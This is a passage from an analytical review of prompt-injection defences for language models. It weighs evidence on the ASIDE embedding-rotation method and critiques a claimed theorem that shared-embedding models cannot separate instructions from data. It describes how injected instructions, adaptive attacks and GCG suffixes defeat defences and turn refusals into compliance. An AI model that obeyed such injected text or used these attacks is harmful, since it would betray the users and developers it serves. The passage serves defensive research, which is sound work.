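The improvement on StruQ comes largely from two models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. For the other four, the average in the last row is about 50% with the standard architecture and 49% with ASIDE. Mistral's gain also calls for some caution, because with ASIDE the model followed only 25.3% of the instructions in the separation test, down from 45.0%. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to a brittle metric, but a model that follows fewer instructions overall will also follow fewer injected ones. When users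 tried to override the developer's instructions, ASIDE lowered their success rate by about nine percentage points on two benchmarks, by under three on a third and not at all on a fourth.

There is better evidence that the rotation itself causes the gain. Zverev and colleagues took a fine-tuned ASIDE model and gave the injected words unrotated embeddings, leaving everything else the same. The model then obeyed the injection almost twice as often. They also trained simple classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens by their activations. With both ASIDE and ISE, the classifiers were perfect at the embedding layer. In later layers, accuracy with ISE fell to about the level of the standard model, while accuracy with ASIDE remained higher.

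All of these attacks came from fixed collections and none was tuned against ASIDE, so they are a weak test. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used stronger adaptive attacks to get past all twelve published language-model defences they tried, raising the attack success rates against two prompt-based defences from as low as 1% to over 95%. An adaptive attack on ASIDE should be easy to run, since the gradient of a rotation can be computed exactly.

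ASIDE may also reduce performance more in systems that act on a user's behalf, where a successful injection can do the most damage. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that adapting ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, made the model worse at calling tools.

### The inseparability argument

Better training or better embeddings might reduce prompt injection without ever eliminating it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim to prove that models with a shared embedding space can't guarantee safety. Safety here means that control decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory, should be the same for any two untrusted texts u and u′ with the same meaning. An attacker should gain nothing by rewording a request, encoding it or adding a meaningless suffix.

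Their theorem has three premises:

1. Untrusted text takes part in the computation behind control decisions. Attention mixes in the attacker's tokens with the rest, and a model that gave them no weight couldn't answer questions about them.
2. The model has to infer where text came from using shared representations, and it will sometimes be wrong. With equal amounts of trusted and untrusted text, the lowest possible error is ½(1 − TV), where TV is 1 if the two kinds of representation never overlap and 0 if they are identical. A TV of 0.9, for instance, means an error of at least 5%.
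3. Any meaning has a practically endless number of wordings, while training covers finitely many, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat the rest alike.

They conclude that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee the property.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true of single embeddings, because developers and attackers use the same words. Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary user messages. But a model's later layers process each word in context, and the paper assumes that the representations overlap there too. Its evidence is that a measure of the difference between two sets of activations was well above zero at every layer tested. A moderate difference doesn't establish overlap, since two clusters can be close together without overlapping.

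The argument depends mostly on the third premise, but the proof of that premise doesn't establish it. Training leaves some wordings unchecked, but this doesn't mean the property fails for any of them, since an unchecked decision can still be correct. The proof shows only that finite training can't certify the property, which is also true of adversarial training on images. A guarantee doesn't always require checking inputs one by one, since a Lipschitz bound covers infinitely many perturbations with a single calculation. However, nobody has a comparable bound for all texts with the same meaning, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant from which to derive one.

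The best evidence for the conclusion is that real models violate the property. Suffixes found by GCG add no meaning to a request, yet they have turned refusals into compliance. Pant and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence. They tried five injection techniques on two models, and both models refused every time. The wording and length of the replies changed, but they concede that this does not violate the property.

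### Whether the argument reaches ASIDE

Pant and colleagues say that ASIDE escapes their theorem because it provides the separation they call for, but this seems too generous. Their exemption requires a label that the attacker can't write, that survives every layer and that attention can't alter. ASIDE's design guarantees only the first condition. The rotation happens once, at the input, and attention then mixes data and instructions in the same residual stream, so how much of the label survives depends on what the network has learned.

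ASIDE undermines the second premise at the embedding layer, since a word no longer has the same vector in both roles. The first premise still holds because the model has to read the data to do its task. The third also holds, because the model learns not to obey rotated text from a finite set of examples, and two wordings of the same injection still produce different embeddings after the rotation.

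The results for Llama 3.1 8B show that a model can encode which tokens are data and still follow injected instructions. With ASIDE, a simple classifier could perfectly identify data tokens at the embedding layer. Yet the model still followed 41.3% of the StruQ injections placed after the data, compared with 43.3% for the standard version.

The other designs that Pant and colleagues exempt impose stricter limits. They include separate encoders that communicate only through a restricted interface, attention masks that keep untrusted tokens out of certain computations, and an external program that decides which tools the model may use. If the program ignores the model's output about permissions, no wording of an email can change its rules. But it enforces only rules that someone can write down. It could block a payment to an unknown account, but no simple rule would detect a summary slanted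 by an injected instruction.
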